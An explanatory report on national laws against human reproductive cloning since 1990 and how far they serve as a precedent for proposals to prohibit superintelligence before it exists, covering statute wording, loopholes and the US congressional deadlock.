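# National bans on human reproductive cloning as a precedent for banning superintelligence before it exists

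## What cloning and superintelligence are, and what it means to ban something not yet made

Human reproductive cloning means making a child who has nearly the same genes as a person who is living or has lived. There is no confirmed case of it, but dozens of countries have outlawed it, many of them in the years after February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. The United Nations tried to write a worldwide treaty between 2001 and 2005 but produced only a non-binding declaration.

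Laws against human reproductive cloning are pre-emptive bans, which governments adopt before anyone has done the prohibited thing. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, cite these laws as proof that governments can stop a technology before anyone builds it. Whether the history supports them depends partly on the biology of cloning, because lawmakers had to decide which step of a laboratory procedure to forbid.

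### Nuclear transfer and the Dolly experiment

Nearly every cell in an animal's body holds the animal's full set of genes in a compartment called the nucleus. Different types of cell, such as nerve and muscle, keep different genes active. Eggs and sperm each carry half a set, and fertilisation joins the halves. Nuclear transfer skips fertilisation. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, then makes the egg divide as though a sperm had entered it. If all goes well, substances in the egg reset the genes of the incoming nucleus, so that the egg can grow into a whole animal even though the nucleus came from a specialised cell, such as an udder or skin cell.

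Dolly was made by a team led by Ian Wilmut at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, the experiment was part of a study of better ways to produce genetically modified farm animals. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes the method. The team grew udder cells from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe in a dish, then cut the serum in the culture medium from 10 to 0.5 per cent for five days to stop the cells growing and dividing. Otherwise, a nucleus that had already begun to copy its chromosomes could end up with too many of them inside the egg. The team removed the nuclei from eggs taken from Scottish Blackface ewes, then applied electrical pulses that fused each udder cell with an egg and started the egg developing. The embryos then spent six days in the tied-off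 oviducts of other sheep.

Fusion worked in 63.8 per cent of attempts and gave 277 reconstructed eggs. The figure of 277, which journalists often repeat as the number of tries, leaves out the failed fusions. The team recovered 247 of the eggs from the oviducts and transferred the 29 that had grown into suitable embryos to 13 surrogate ewes. One ewe became pregnant and gave birth to one lamb on 5 July 1996. Genetic markers matched the lamb to the udder cells, as did her white face, since the surrogate was a black-faced sheep.

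Wilmut and colleagues also made lambs from fetal and embryonic cells in the same series of experiments. Across all three cell types, ultrasound scans found 21 fetuses, and 62 per cent of them died before birth, compared with an estimated 6 per cent after natural mating. Of the eight lambs born alive, one died within minutes. Such losses became a large part of the medical case against trying the technique in women.

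Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Another sheep, cloned from an embryo's cell, had been alive in Cambridge as early as 1984. In the 1970s the biologist John Gurdon and his colleagues had moved nuclei from adult frog skin into eggs and obtained tadpoles, but none became frogs. Many biologists believed that the genes of an adult mammal's cell could not restart completely enough to produce a living animal. A clone of a human embryo would be the twin of someone not yet born, but cloning an adult would produce what the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) calls a "delayed" genetic twin, in this case of a person already known. Their genes would match almost perfectly, except that a small number of genes sit outside the nucleus and the egg supplies some or all of those. The twin would not have an identical character either, because the twin would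 have grown in a different womb and at a different time.

### One procedure, two purposes

Research cloning means making a cloned human embryo to obtain cells, with no pregnancy intended. Its supporters often call it therapeutic cloning because they hope to grow tissue that matches a patient's genes, so that the immune system does not reject it.

Most of the process of cloning to obtain stem cells is identical to reproductive cloning. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) compares the two. In both, a scientist performs nuclear transfer and stimulates the egg to divide, aiming to produce a blastocyst, an early embryo of 64 to 200 cells. To make a child, a doctor would then place the blastocyst in a womb. To obtain stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue, a scientist instead takes cells out of the blastocyst four or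 five days after the transfer and cultures them, without ever placing the embryo in a womb.

A legislature can therefore choose between two kinds of ban. What the cloning debate calls a partial ban forbids placing a cloned embryo in a womb and leaves research cloning to each country's own rules. Under the UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, for example, which targets only that step, anyone who places in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" faces up to ten years in prison. The other option is a total ban, which stops research cloning as well by forbidding all human nuclear transfer.

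A practical argument for the wider prohibition is that a laboratory making cloned embryos for research is one step short of a cloned pregnancy. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission recognised from the outset that any transfer of a body cell's nucleus into a human egg creates an embryo that someone could apparently implant. The National Research Council panel thought a criminal penalty for implantation would deal with that worry, and added that none of its findings in favour of a ban on reproductive cloning would support a ban on research cloning. The dangers it listed to the pregnant woman, the fetus and the newborn arise only in a pregnancy, but the panel also counted the risk to women who donate eggs, and research cloning needs human eggs too.

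The dispute concerned not only enforcement but also the embryo, which research cloning destroys. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), by the President's Council on Bioethics, has a chapter on terminology. The Council, which advised President George W. Bush, held that the act and its product are the same whatever the scientist intends. It pointed out that nobody speaks of "reproductive IVF" and "therapeutic IVF", although in vitro fertilisation is also used for different purposes. Some critics objected to the term "reproductive cloning" because all cloning reproduces, in that it creates a new embryo. Others objected to "therapeutic" because the procedure does not treat the embryo. Some scientists wanted to avoid the word "cloning" for the research altogether, and the Council replied that a purely technical name hides what the technique produces. The Council unanimously recommended a ban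 on reproductive cloning. On research cloning, it voted ten to seven for a four-year moratorium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*. National parliaments and the United Nations later divided along much the same line.

### Superintelligence and the statement of October 2025

The demand to prohibit superintelligence reached a wide public in October 2025 through the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement's web page gives a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

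*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The preamble to the statement uses a stricter definition, under which such systems would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every living mathematician, programmer and lawyer but remained poor at some other kinds of thinking might meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition comes with a test for deciding whether a system meets it.

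The signatories ask for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They do not specify who would judge whether these conditions have been met, or how.

In 2002 the National Research Council panel wanted its cloning ban reconsidered only if a new scientific review found the procedure likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue suggested that reconsideration was warranted. The 2025 statement on superintelligence also includes safety and public consent. But the panel asked for a review of the scientific and medical evidence within five years, while the 2025 statement sets no date for review, so a prohibition on its terms could stand indefinitely without anyone having to review it.

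### The legal forms

People use the word "ban" for many instruments. A statute passed by a legislature binds everyone within its territory, including private clinics and companies, and can carry prison terms. In June 1997, President Clinton asked Congress for a statute prohibiting any attempt to create a human being by the method that produced Dolly the sheep (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*).

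Three months earlier he had used a funding ban, which is quicker but weaker. Within days of the news from Scotland, he told federal agencies not to spend money on cloning human beings. The order needed no vote, but it covered only public money. For privately funded work, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended asking firms, doctors and scientific societies to comply voluntarily while Congress worked on a law.

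A moratorium is a prohibition that lapses on a set date or once a stated condition holds. It can be a statute. The Commission wanted the federal law to include a sunset clause, so that Congress would have to decide after three to five years whether the country still needed it. A moratorium can also be voluntary, like biologists' pause in the 1970s on experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. The National Research Council panel used a dictionary definition, "a temporary ban on the use or production of something". It judged that an enforceable ban with substantial penalties would deter human cloning better than a moratorium or a voluntary system, because private fertility clinics already had many of the necessary techniques and some groups had announced that they meant to clone people.

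A treaty legally binds the states that join it, but most of them must still pass their own laws before anyone can be imprisoned under it. States adopt a declaration by vote, and it does not legally bind them.

The 2025 statement is a petition and does not specify which of these forms the prohibition should take. Its supporters describe it in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The closest existing category seems to be a moratorium with conditions instead of an end date, although meeting the two conditions would permit governments to lift the prohibition, not oblige them to.

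### What was missing in 1997 and what is missing in 2026

When Clinton proposed his statute, scientists had a method that had worked once, in a sheep. Nobody had used it to make a human embryo, and it was not obvious that anyone could. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission noted that the result might not be repeatable even in sheep, and that human embryos switch on their own genes at the four-to-eight-cell stage, earlier than sheep embryos do, which leaves the egg less time to reset the incoming nucleus. *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing*, in *Scientific American*, gave the same caution about other species. Five years later, the President's Council on Bioethics still had no proof that a cloned human embryo could develop to birth. Its members assumed that it could, because other mammals had done so, and remarked that without this assumption there would be nothing to discuss.

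Governments rushed to ban a procedure "that had never been done or even tried", as the Stanford law professor Greely wrote in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). (Scientists later cloned human embryos, and monkeys.) Yet lawmakers could describe the forbidden act in one sentence. It was a known physical step, placing a particular kind of embryo in a womb, and a court could establish whether someone had taken it.

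Superintelligence does not exist yet either, but much of what leads towards it already does and is on sale. On 1 December 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) discussed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence alongside an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. Even so, OpenAI, one of the firms nearest to building superintelligence, places it in the future. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders wrote of looking "ahead to superintelligence".

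Nobody can identify the last step to superintelligence. The definition names a level of performance, and developers approach that level by improving systems they already have. A legislature that bans the level itself may recognise it only after a developer has reached it. It can instead ban something earlier, as some 2026 bills do by listing precursor traits, which are capabilities that the drafters think lead to superintelligence. This resembles the total ban on cloning more than the partial one, because an earlier ban also prohibits work that people want for other reasons.

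### Three questions to ask of a precedent

A president's bill that never passes is weak evidence that governments will forbid a technology that doesn't exist yet, and so is a declaration without legal force. A statute with a ten-year prison sentence is strong evidence, but only for the country that passed it. The scope of a ban also matters, because a state may have outlawed reproductive cloning while licensing the research that makes it easier.

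It is harder to tell whether the bans caused the absence of cloned children, because that absence would look the same whether the laws deterred people or nobody could, or wanted to, try. Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned reproductive cloning, and that he knew of no attempts in those countries either. If he is right, the bans cannot be the whole explanation, but they might still be part of it. A doctor who fears prison at home may not bother to move abroad, and a law can strengthen a professional taboo well beyond its country's borders. Separating these possibilities requires evidence about who tried, what stopped them and how difficult the procedure was at the time.

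Parliaments had reasons for banning reproductive cloning when they did, and those reasons may or may not apply to AI. Suppose they banned it readily because almost nobody stood to lose by it. The precedent would then carry over to other technologies that few people want, but it would be weak evidence about one in which large companies and powerful states have already invested. Even if a cloning law never stopped a doctor, it could still show that legislators will act on a forecast. A campaigner would then have to show why they acted and whether the same reasons could lead them to act again.

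## How national parliaments banned reproductive cloning, 1990 to 2004

### Laws older than Dolly

Germany had already banned human cloning for six years when the news of Dolly broke in February 1997. The Bundestag passed the Embryo Protection Act (*Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen*) in 1990, and it took effect on 1 January 1991. Section 6 makes it a crime to artificially produce a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person. The penalty is up to five years in prison or a fine. Placing such an embryo in a woman carries the same penalty, and attempts are also crimes.

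Most of the Act is about fertility treatment. It forbids doctors to transfer more than three embryos in one cycle, to start a pregnancy in a surrogate mother, or to choose sperm by sex except to avoid serious hereditary disease. Cloning was one of many things that legislators did not want done with embryos. The Act also forbids making or using an embryo for any purpose except a pregnancy, so research cloning is illegal too, according to *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, an overview from the German bioethics centre DRZE. A month after the news about Dolly, the Bundestag asked the government whether the animal experiments required changes to the Act. The government approved its reply, *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz* (1998), fifteen months later, and section 6 has kept its original wording.

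Britain also had an embryo law from 1990. It grew out of a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, which the government set up in 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* required a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body. No licence could permit "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from someone else's cell. This banned cloning, but it described a different method from the one that later produced Dolly, in which scientists replace the nucleus of an egg.

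Britain therefore relied on its general licensing requirement to cover cloning by Dolly's method. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, said that it would never license reproductive cloning. On 2 November 2001 the health minister Lord Hunt of Kings Heath assured the House of Lords that anyone who went ahead without a licence would be committing a crime, but on 15 November a judge ruled that they would not be.

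Three Australian states, Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia, had also put cloning prohibitions in their fertility laws, although an Australian Parliament committee found it uncertain how to interpret them. Some bans that seem to have followed Dolly were therefore in force before she was born. They are good evidence that legislators will forbid something remote, because in 1990 nobody had cloned a mammal from an adult cell. But these parliaments only had to add a clause to a statute they were going to pass anyway, so the bans are weaker evidence that legislators will make a special effort to forbid something remote.

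### Britain's Act of 2001

Bruno Quintavalle, a ProLife Alliance campaigner who opposed cloning, brought the case that exposed the gap in British law. The Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* recounts his argument that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. Government lawyers had noticed the problem in 1997 and advised that a court would follow the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos, rather than its literal wording.

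On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane read the statute literally. He called the government's case powerful and gave it permission to appeal, but under his ruling anyone in Britain could, for the time being, make a cloned embryo without a licence, whether for research or to produce a child.

According to the official notes from the UK Parliament, the government introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 21 November. The Lords took it through every stage on 26 November, and the Commons did the same on 29 November. The Act received royal assent and took effect on 4 December, thirteen days after the bill's introduction and nineteen days after the ruling.

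Lord Hunt, who took the *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* through the House of Lords, moved its second reading on 26 November 2001 and said he made no apologies for the speed. He said a government would normally wait for the appeal, but an American company had announced the previous day that it had cloned human embryos. In the House of Commons debate, the health minister Hazel Blears added that people from overseas had said they meant to come to Britain to clone. Opponents in the Lords took this to mean Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor.

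Parliament passed the bill in thirteen days, but the Act came nearly five years after the news about Dolly. Ministers had announced in August 2000 that they would put the ban into statute, and the governing Labour Party had promised it in its election manifesto. Baroness Walmsley, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government had then left it out of that year's legislative programme. The bill moved quickly only after a court removed what had been thought to be an existing ban.

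The UK's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 created only one offence, which was placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a prosecution needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The offence was aimed at the person who placed the embryo, but Lord Hunt said the woman might also be liable under ordinary criminal law if she took an active and knowing part.

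Opposition in both Houses came largely from people who wanted a wider ban. Baroness Knight of Collingtree, who regarded all human cloning as reproductive, said the bill would still allow people to put a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, to export one, and perhaps to implant one made from a human cell and a cow's egg. She also objected to using the full power of Parliament to stop one doctor ("some sledgehammer, some nut"). Blears acknowledged several of the gaps and promised to return to them if the government lost its appeal. The Lords passed the bill without amendment.

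The government won its appeal in January 2002, when the Court of Appeal overturned Crane's ruling. In 2003 the law lords confirmed that the regulator's powers covered human embryos whether or not they came from fertilisation. Research cloning could therefore go ahead under licence, as ministers had wanted. If Parliament had waited two months, the courts would have closed the gap without the 2001 Act. The Act still put into statute a ban that had depended on a regulator's refusal to issue licences, and it raised the maximum sentence to ten years, from the two that the 1990 Act set for unlicensed work with embryos.

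Seven years later Parliament repealed the Act and, instead of defining which embryos were banned, defined which were allowed. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* allows only a "permitted embryo" to be placed in a woman. It must come from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, with no altered DNA and no cells added from outside. Ministers may make an exception for a treatment that prevents serious disease caused by mitochondrial DNA, the small set of genes outside the nucleus. Defining the permitted embryo meant that the drafters no longer had to anticipate every way of making a clone.

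### Nine statutes in eight countries

Britain's parliament moved faster than any other in the table below. The Australian Parliament's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* took about six months from bill to assent. Canada took nearly two years and three successive bills. France took just over three years because its ban was part of a revision of all its bioethics law. Japan's legislature passed a cloning law in 2000. Guidelines on human embryonic stem cells followed in September 2001, according to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics*, a comparison of Japan and South Korea.

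| Year | Country | What the law forbids | Maximum penalty | Expiry date | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Germany | Making an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, fetus or person; placing it in a woman | 5 years or a fine | None | Illegal |
| 1990 | Britain | Making or using any embryo without a licence; replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | 2 years without a licence; 10 years for replacing the nucleus | None | Legal with a licence |
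| 1999 | Israel | Creating a complete human being genetically identical to another person or fetus | 4 years or a fine (as of 2024) | After 5 years, with later renewals | Legal |
| 2000 | Japan | Placing a cloned embryo in the womb of a woman or an animal | 10 years, 10 million yen, or both | None | Left to ministry guidelines |
| 2001 | Britain | Placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation | 10 years, a fine, or both | None (repealed by the 2008 Act) | Legal with a licence |
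| 2002 | Australia | Making a cloned embryo; placing it in a human or an animal | 15 years | None, but a compulsory review | Illegal until a change in the law in 2006 |
| 2004 | South Korea | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb, continuing the pregnancy or delivering the child | 10 years | None | Legal for research on rare or incurable diseases |
| 2004 | Canada | Making a cloned embryo; placing it in a human, an animal or an artificial device | 10 years, 500,000 Canadian dollars, or both | None | Illegal |
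| 2004 | France | Any procedure intended to produce a child genetically identical to another person | 30 years and 7.5 million euros | None | Illegal (up to 7 years) |

All eight countries forbade the birth of a cloned child, but they differed over research cloning. At the end of 2004, Germany, Australia, Canada and France banned it too, Britain, Israel and South Korea allowed it, and Japan had left the question to officials. Australia's statute required an independent review. In December 2006, after the prime minister had given members a free vote, parliament kept the ban on reproductive cloning but legalised research cloning, ending a four-year ban that people had a practical reason to oppose.

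Israel is the only country in the table whose ban had an expiry date. The Knesset passed the law unanimously on 29 December 1998. Its sponsor, Hagai Merom, told BioWorld that he proposed it because of reports about Dolly and rumours of human experiments. The State of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) was to last five years, during which an advisory committee would follow the science. The Knesset has renewed it repeatedly, though not always in time. In 2009 Meir Sheetrit, chairman of the Knesset's science committee, complained that the government had missed the deadline, as it had at the first renewal. The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-cloning law renewed for 7 years* quotes him as calling the government "asleep on the job". He said that anyone who had tried to clone a person during the gap would have gone unpunished.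 The first gap seems to have lasted about twelve weeks, from early January to the end of March 2004.

Even so, Sheetrit's committee decided against a permanent ban after scientists objected to one. The Israeli government's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention Bill (Amendment No. 5)* (2024) kept to that policy. It proposed extending the law, which was due to expire on 29 May 2024, to May 2029, on the ground that a safe new method might appear within four or five years. The existing law forbade using genetically altered eggs or sperm to create a person, and the bill would add other kinds of cell, because laboratories might one day create a person without eggs or sperm. Unlike Germany's permanent statute, the Israeli law had an expiry date, which gave officials an occasion to review how it described the science.

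### Three ways of describing the offence

A parliament that forbids something nobody has done must guess how people will eventually do it. The drafters of the cloning laws used three main approaches: naming a technique, describing the genetic result, or forbidding placement of the embryo in a womb. Many statutes combine these approaches, each of which fails to cover some cases.

Britain's 1990 clause on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell shows how quickly a description of a technique can go out of date. Six years later, Dolly was born by a method that the wording did not cover. A law that named Dolly's method would have had the same problem ten years after that. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells back into stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. This technique, called cell reprogramming, resets a skin cell without putting its nucleus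 into an egg.

A reprogrammed cell does not grow into an animal by itself, partly because it does not readily form a placenta. In mice, scientists have got around this by combining reprogrammed cells with an early embryo whose cells have double the normal number of chromosomes. Such an embryo can form a placenta but not a whole animal, and the resulting mouse descends entirely from the reprogrammed cells. *Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies* reports that viable mice have been cloned this way, and warns that the method has consequences for future laws, although it does not appear to be in use with human cells. *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)* agrees that the method could in theory clone a human being, but points out that ordinary human stem cells resemble a type of mouse cell that performs poorly in this procedure.

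Another possible route is to use embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that arrange themselves much as an embryo does. Scientists make them to study early development. In the talk *Exhuming Dolly's corpse*, Koplin (2025), a bioethicist at Monash University in Melbourne, argues that it may soon become possible to grow one into a child. Koplin cites a human model from 2023 that contained all the cell types of an embryo, and pregnancies started in monkeys that year with monkey models. If the stem cells came from an adult's skin, the child would be that adult's genetic twin, created without nuclear transfer.

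A ban on nuclear transfer would not apply to such a child. Koplin gives the laws of several American states as examples, and adds Canada, whose Act defines a clone as an embryo that results from manipulating human reproductive material or an existing embryo. The Canadian gap is doubtful. The Act's definition of human reproductive material includes any human cell, so a skin cell would seem to qualify. (Koplin does warn his audience that he is not a lawyer.)

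Legislators who define cloning by its genetic result do not need to predict the technique. Germany's section 6 would apply to an embryo split in two in a dish as readily as to a copy of an adult. But the word "same" causes difficulty, because a clone made by the Dolly method also has mitochondrial DNA from the egg. This is only about 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the total, but as DRZE explains, if "same" means "identical", section 6 does not cover the Dolly method. Many German legal writers therefore read "same" as "comparable". Israel's original definition was stricter still. GLPHR's *Middle East*, a collection of statutes, gives it as a human being "chromosomally and genetically absolutely identical to another person or fetus". Read literally, the law that the Knesset passed in response to Dolly did not forbid creating a human being by the same method.

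Australian lawyers had the same concern. *What exactly is an exact copy?* examined whether Australia's rules were clear enough to deter cloning and let researchers know what was allowed, and recommended following Britain's 2001 Act instead. Australia's 2002 statute took a different approach, stating that copying the set of genes in the nucleus is enough and that the copy need not be identical.

A child cloned from a reprogrammed cell would get no mitochondria from a donor egg, so even "absolutely identical" might fit, apart from chance mutations. Lawyers can still dispute whether a cluster of reprogrammed skin cells is an "embryo", which the German Act defines by reference to a fertilised egg or a cell taken from an embryo. They had to ask the same question about nuclear transfer. In a 2004 opinion, Germany's national ethics council, the Nationaler Ethikrat, treated it as separate from whether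 the genes are the same.

Japan in 2000 and Britain in 2001 made it an offence to transfer a cloned embryo to a womb. The British Act named no technique, and Blears said that this would cover methods that "may currently be considered unachievable or impossible". The scope of such a law still depends on which wombs it mentions: Britain's Act applied only to transfer into a woman, while Japan's also covers animals and Canada's includes artificial devices.

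The British test had another gap because it depended only on whether the embryo came from fertilisation. If a clinic fertilised an egg, split the embryo, used one half and froze the other, a doctor could place the second half in a womb years later, and the child would be a delayed twin of the first. This would not have been an offence under the 2001 Act, because both embryos came from fertilisation. Lord Hunt replied that the 1990 Act still applied to such embryos and that the regulator had said it would not license splitting for treatment. Someone might also have argued that the 2001 Act did not cover cloning by adding reprogrammed cells to a host embryo, because the host begins as a fertilised egg. The 2008 Act closes that gap by forbidding the addition of cells from outside the embryo.

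The 2008 rule left another gap. It bans placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo", so it does not apply to an embryo model if the model is not legally an embryo. Such a model would also be a clone of the person whose cell it was made from. The legal scholar Emily Jackson points out the gap in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* and concludes that transferring a model to a woman's uterus could be lawful. She does not expect this to happen, because it would be dangerous and would breach a doctor's professional duties, but she recommends that Parliament close the gap. British lawmakers have described what is banned three times, in 1990, 2001 and 2008, and a new technique may fall outside the latest description as well.

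A definition works better when it combines the genetic result with the act of transfer. Biopolitical Times' *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* reports that a group led by the physician Bernard Lo proposed such a ban. It would prohibit implanting in any uterus, human or not, a "totipotent entity" (one able to develop into a complete organism) that is nearly identical genetically to a person who exists or has existed. "Nearly identical" avoids disputes over differences in mitochondrial DNA, and "entity" avoids disputes over what counts as an embryo. The ban would still not cover an artificial womb unless a court classified it as a uterus.

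Australian law is already nearly this broad. Koplin finds neither gap there, since the law now defines an embryo by its human genome and its potential to develop, whatever its origin. But according to *Human Blastoid*, a review of one kind of embryo model, models made from a particular person's cells count as human embryos in Australia, so scientists need ethical approval to study them. A definition broad enough to cover unknown methods will probably also cover some laboratory work that nobody meant to stop.

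### How many countries

Published counts of countries with bans differ by a factor of two, and some rest on weak evidence. *The Prospect of Human Cloning* (Daar, 2003), an American law review article, puts the number of European nations with bans at twenty. Its footnote lists only eighteen, taken from an article published in 2000, and omits Germany and Britain. Nineteen states signed a Council of Europe protocol against human cloning in January 1998, and the footnote lists all of them except France. The list therefore seems to count signatures on the protocol rather than enforceable national statutes.

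A reasonable estimate is that about thirty countries had banned reproductive cloning by the beginning of 2005, with an error of perhaps ten in either direction. The table lists eight. Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore also had statutes by then, and the eighteen countries in Daar's footnote bring the total to thirty. Some of those eighteen, such as Spain and Norway, certainly had bans in their own law, but others may only have signed the protocol. The total also leaves out Latin America, where Peru and Colombia had both made cloning a crime.

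The number since then is harder to establish. Around 2010 Biopolitical Times wrote of "some five dozen" countries with bans. If that figure used the same definition, about thirty more countries would have passed bans in five years, while public interest in cloning was fading. Some countries did legislate in that period, including Brazil and Portugal, but much of the difference probably comes from broader counting criteria. In 2024 the Israeli government counted more than 30 countries that prohibit reproductive cloning and about 15 that allow research cloning. Its first figure is consistent with sixty bans, but a government that knew of sixty would be unlikely to write "more than 30".

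Whether a country had banned cloning can depend on the definition of a ban, as Britain shows. In October 2001 no British statute mentioned the Dolly method, but the regulator refused to license it and the government considered its use a crime. Britain would therefore have appeared in a survey that counted any legal obstacle but not in one that counted only explicit statutes. A month later Crane ruled that existing law did not cover the method, and Britain would have appeared in neither. The appeal courts then decided that the law had covered it all along. Researchers also have to decide how to count ministry guidelines that carry no criminal penalty, state laws in countries without a federal one, and a temporary law like Israel's in the months after it lapsed.

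Not every country bans human reproductive cloning. The United States, for example, has no federal ban, so *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)* is wrong to describe the practice as illegal and punishable "worldwide".

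## Why the United States Congress never passed a cloning ban

Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning. The President's Council on Bioethics later pointed out that when the House of Representatives voted in July 2001, nearly every member supported a ban on at least one form of cloning. Congress has never enacted a ban because its members disagreed about whether it should also cover research cloning, and enough of them on each side preferred no law to the other side's bill that neither bill became law.

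### The funding ban and the commission's advice

President Clinton's funding ban of March 1997 filled a gap in older rules. In 1994 he had told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, not to fund the creation of embryos for research. In January 1996 Congress went further with the Dickey Amendment, a rider to the health budget that also barred funding for research that destroys embryos. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the rider bound only the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The White House (1997) announced that its review of the restrictions had found loopholes that could allow someone to clone a human being. Clinton's *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) extended the prohibition to every federal agency. CGS's *Federal Policies on Cloning*,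 a history by an advocacy group that wants reproductive cloning outlawed, calls the order largely symbolic because it did not touch private money.

When the National Bioethics Advisory Commission reported in June 1997, its members agreed on one objection, that the technique was not safe to use in humans. They had only about three months to work, and they left the deeper moral questions for later debate. This helps to explain why they proposed a ban with a sunset clause of three to five years. In that time the technique might become safer, and the country could debate the moral questions. They also asked Congress to word the law so that it did not hinder other research. They made no recommendation about research cloning, because nobody had yet isolated human embryonic stem cells.

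Clinton sent Congress a bill based on this advice on 9 June. A draft in the files of his Domestic Policy Council would have expired after five years, and it expressly protected the cloning of DNA, cells and tissues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloning*, nobody introduced the bill that year. Congress may have had its best chance to pass a ban then, because the two rival bills that later blocked each other did not yet exist.

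### The Senate vote of February 1998

On 7 January 1998, journalists reported that Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, intended to clone a human being and had eight volunteers. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois later told the Senate that Seed had no laboratory and no training in biology, and that a bank had recently foreclosed on his home. Even so, members of Congress introduced six more cloning bills within weeks.

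Two of the proposals set the pattern for the next decade. Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, proposed a total ban with criminal penalties. The Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed a partial ban that protected research cloning but set a $1 million fine for placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Their bill would have lapsed after ten years.

Republican leaders brought the total ban to the Senate floor about a week after its introduction, without a committee hearing. Sixty of the hundred senators must agree to end debate before a contested bill can go ahead. On 11 February only 42, all Republicans, voted to end debate, and 54 voted against. CGS describes this as a filibuster, but the bill's supporters did not have even a simple majority. Twelve Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against, including Richard Lugar, whom the Congressional Record (1998) lists as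 a co-sponsor of an identical bill eight days earlier.

The Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998) contains the debate. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, said that he, his wife and his daughter had all been diagnosed with cancer, which had killed his parents and brother. He also cited letters from 27 Nobel laureates and from 71 patient groups and scientific organisations. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina feared that the bill would stop research that might help his daughter, who had diabetes. Other senators, including Joe Biden and Robert Byrd, objected mainly to the haste, so probably not all of the 54 votes came from firm opponents of a total ban. Orrin Hatch of Utah voted to proceed, but complained that the bill defined neither "embryo" nor "somatic cell" (a body cell).

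Bond replied that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could stop doctors from implanting them. He also challenged his opponents to name one mainstream scientist who was making cloned human embryos to fight disease. They could not, since scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells later that year. The patient groups were defending research that they hoped would lead to a treatment, and that prospect was enough to turn senators against the bill.

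After the vote, nobody tried to pass the Feinstein–Kennedy bill. The biotechnology industry had officially supported it, but CGS says the industry made no effort to get it passed once the total ban had failed.

### The House votes and later attempts

Congress returned to the subject around the end of 2000, when two groups announced that they would try to clone people. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, sponsored a House bill to ban all human cloning. An almost identical bill of 2005 carried penalties of up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of at least $1 million. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning that would let registered researchers make cloned embryos. *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet*, a news report for clinicians, says the House rejected his amendment to permit research cloning by 249 to 178. The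 House then passed Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001 by 265 to 162, with the support of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents.

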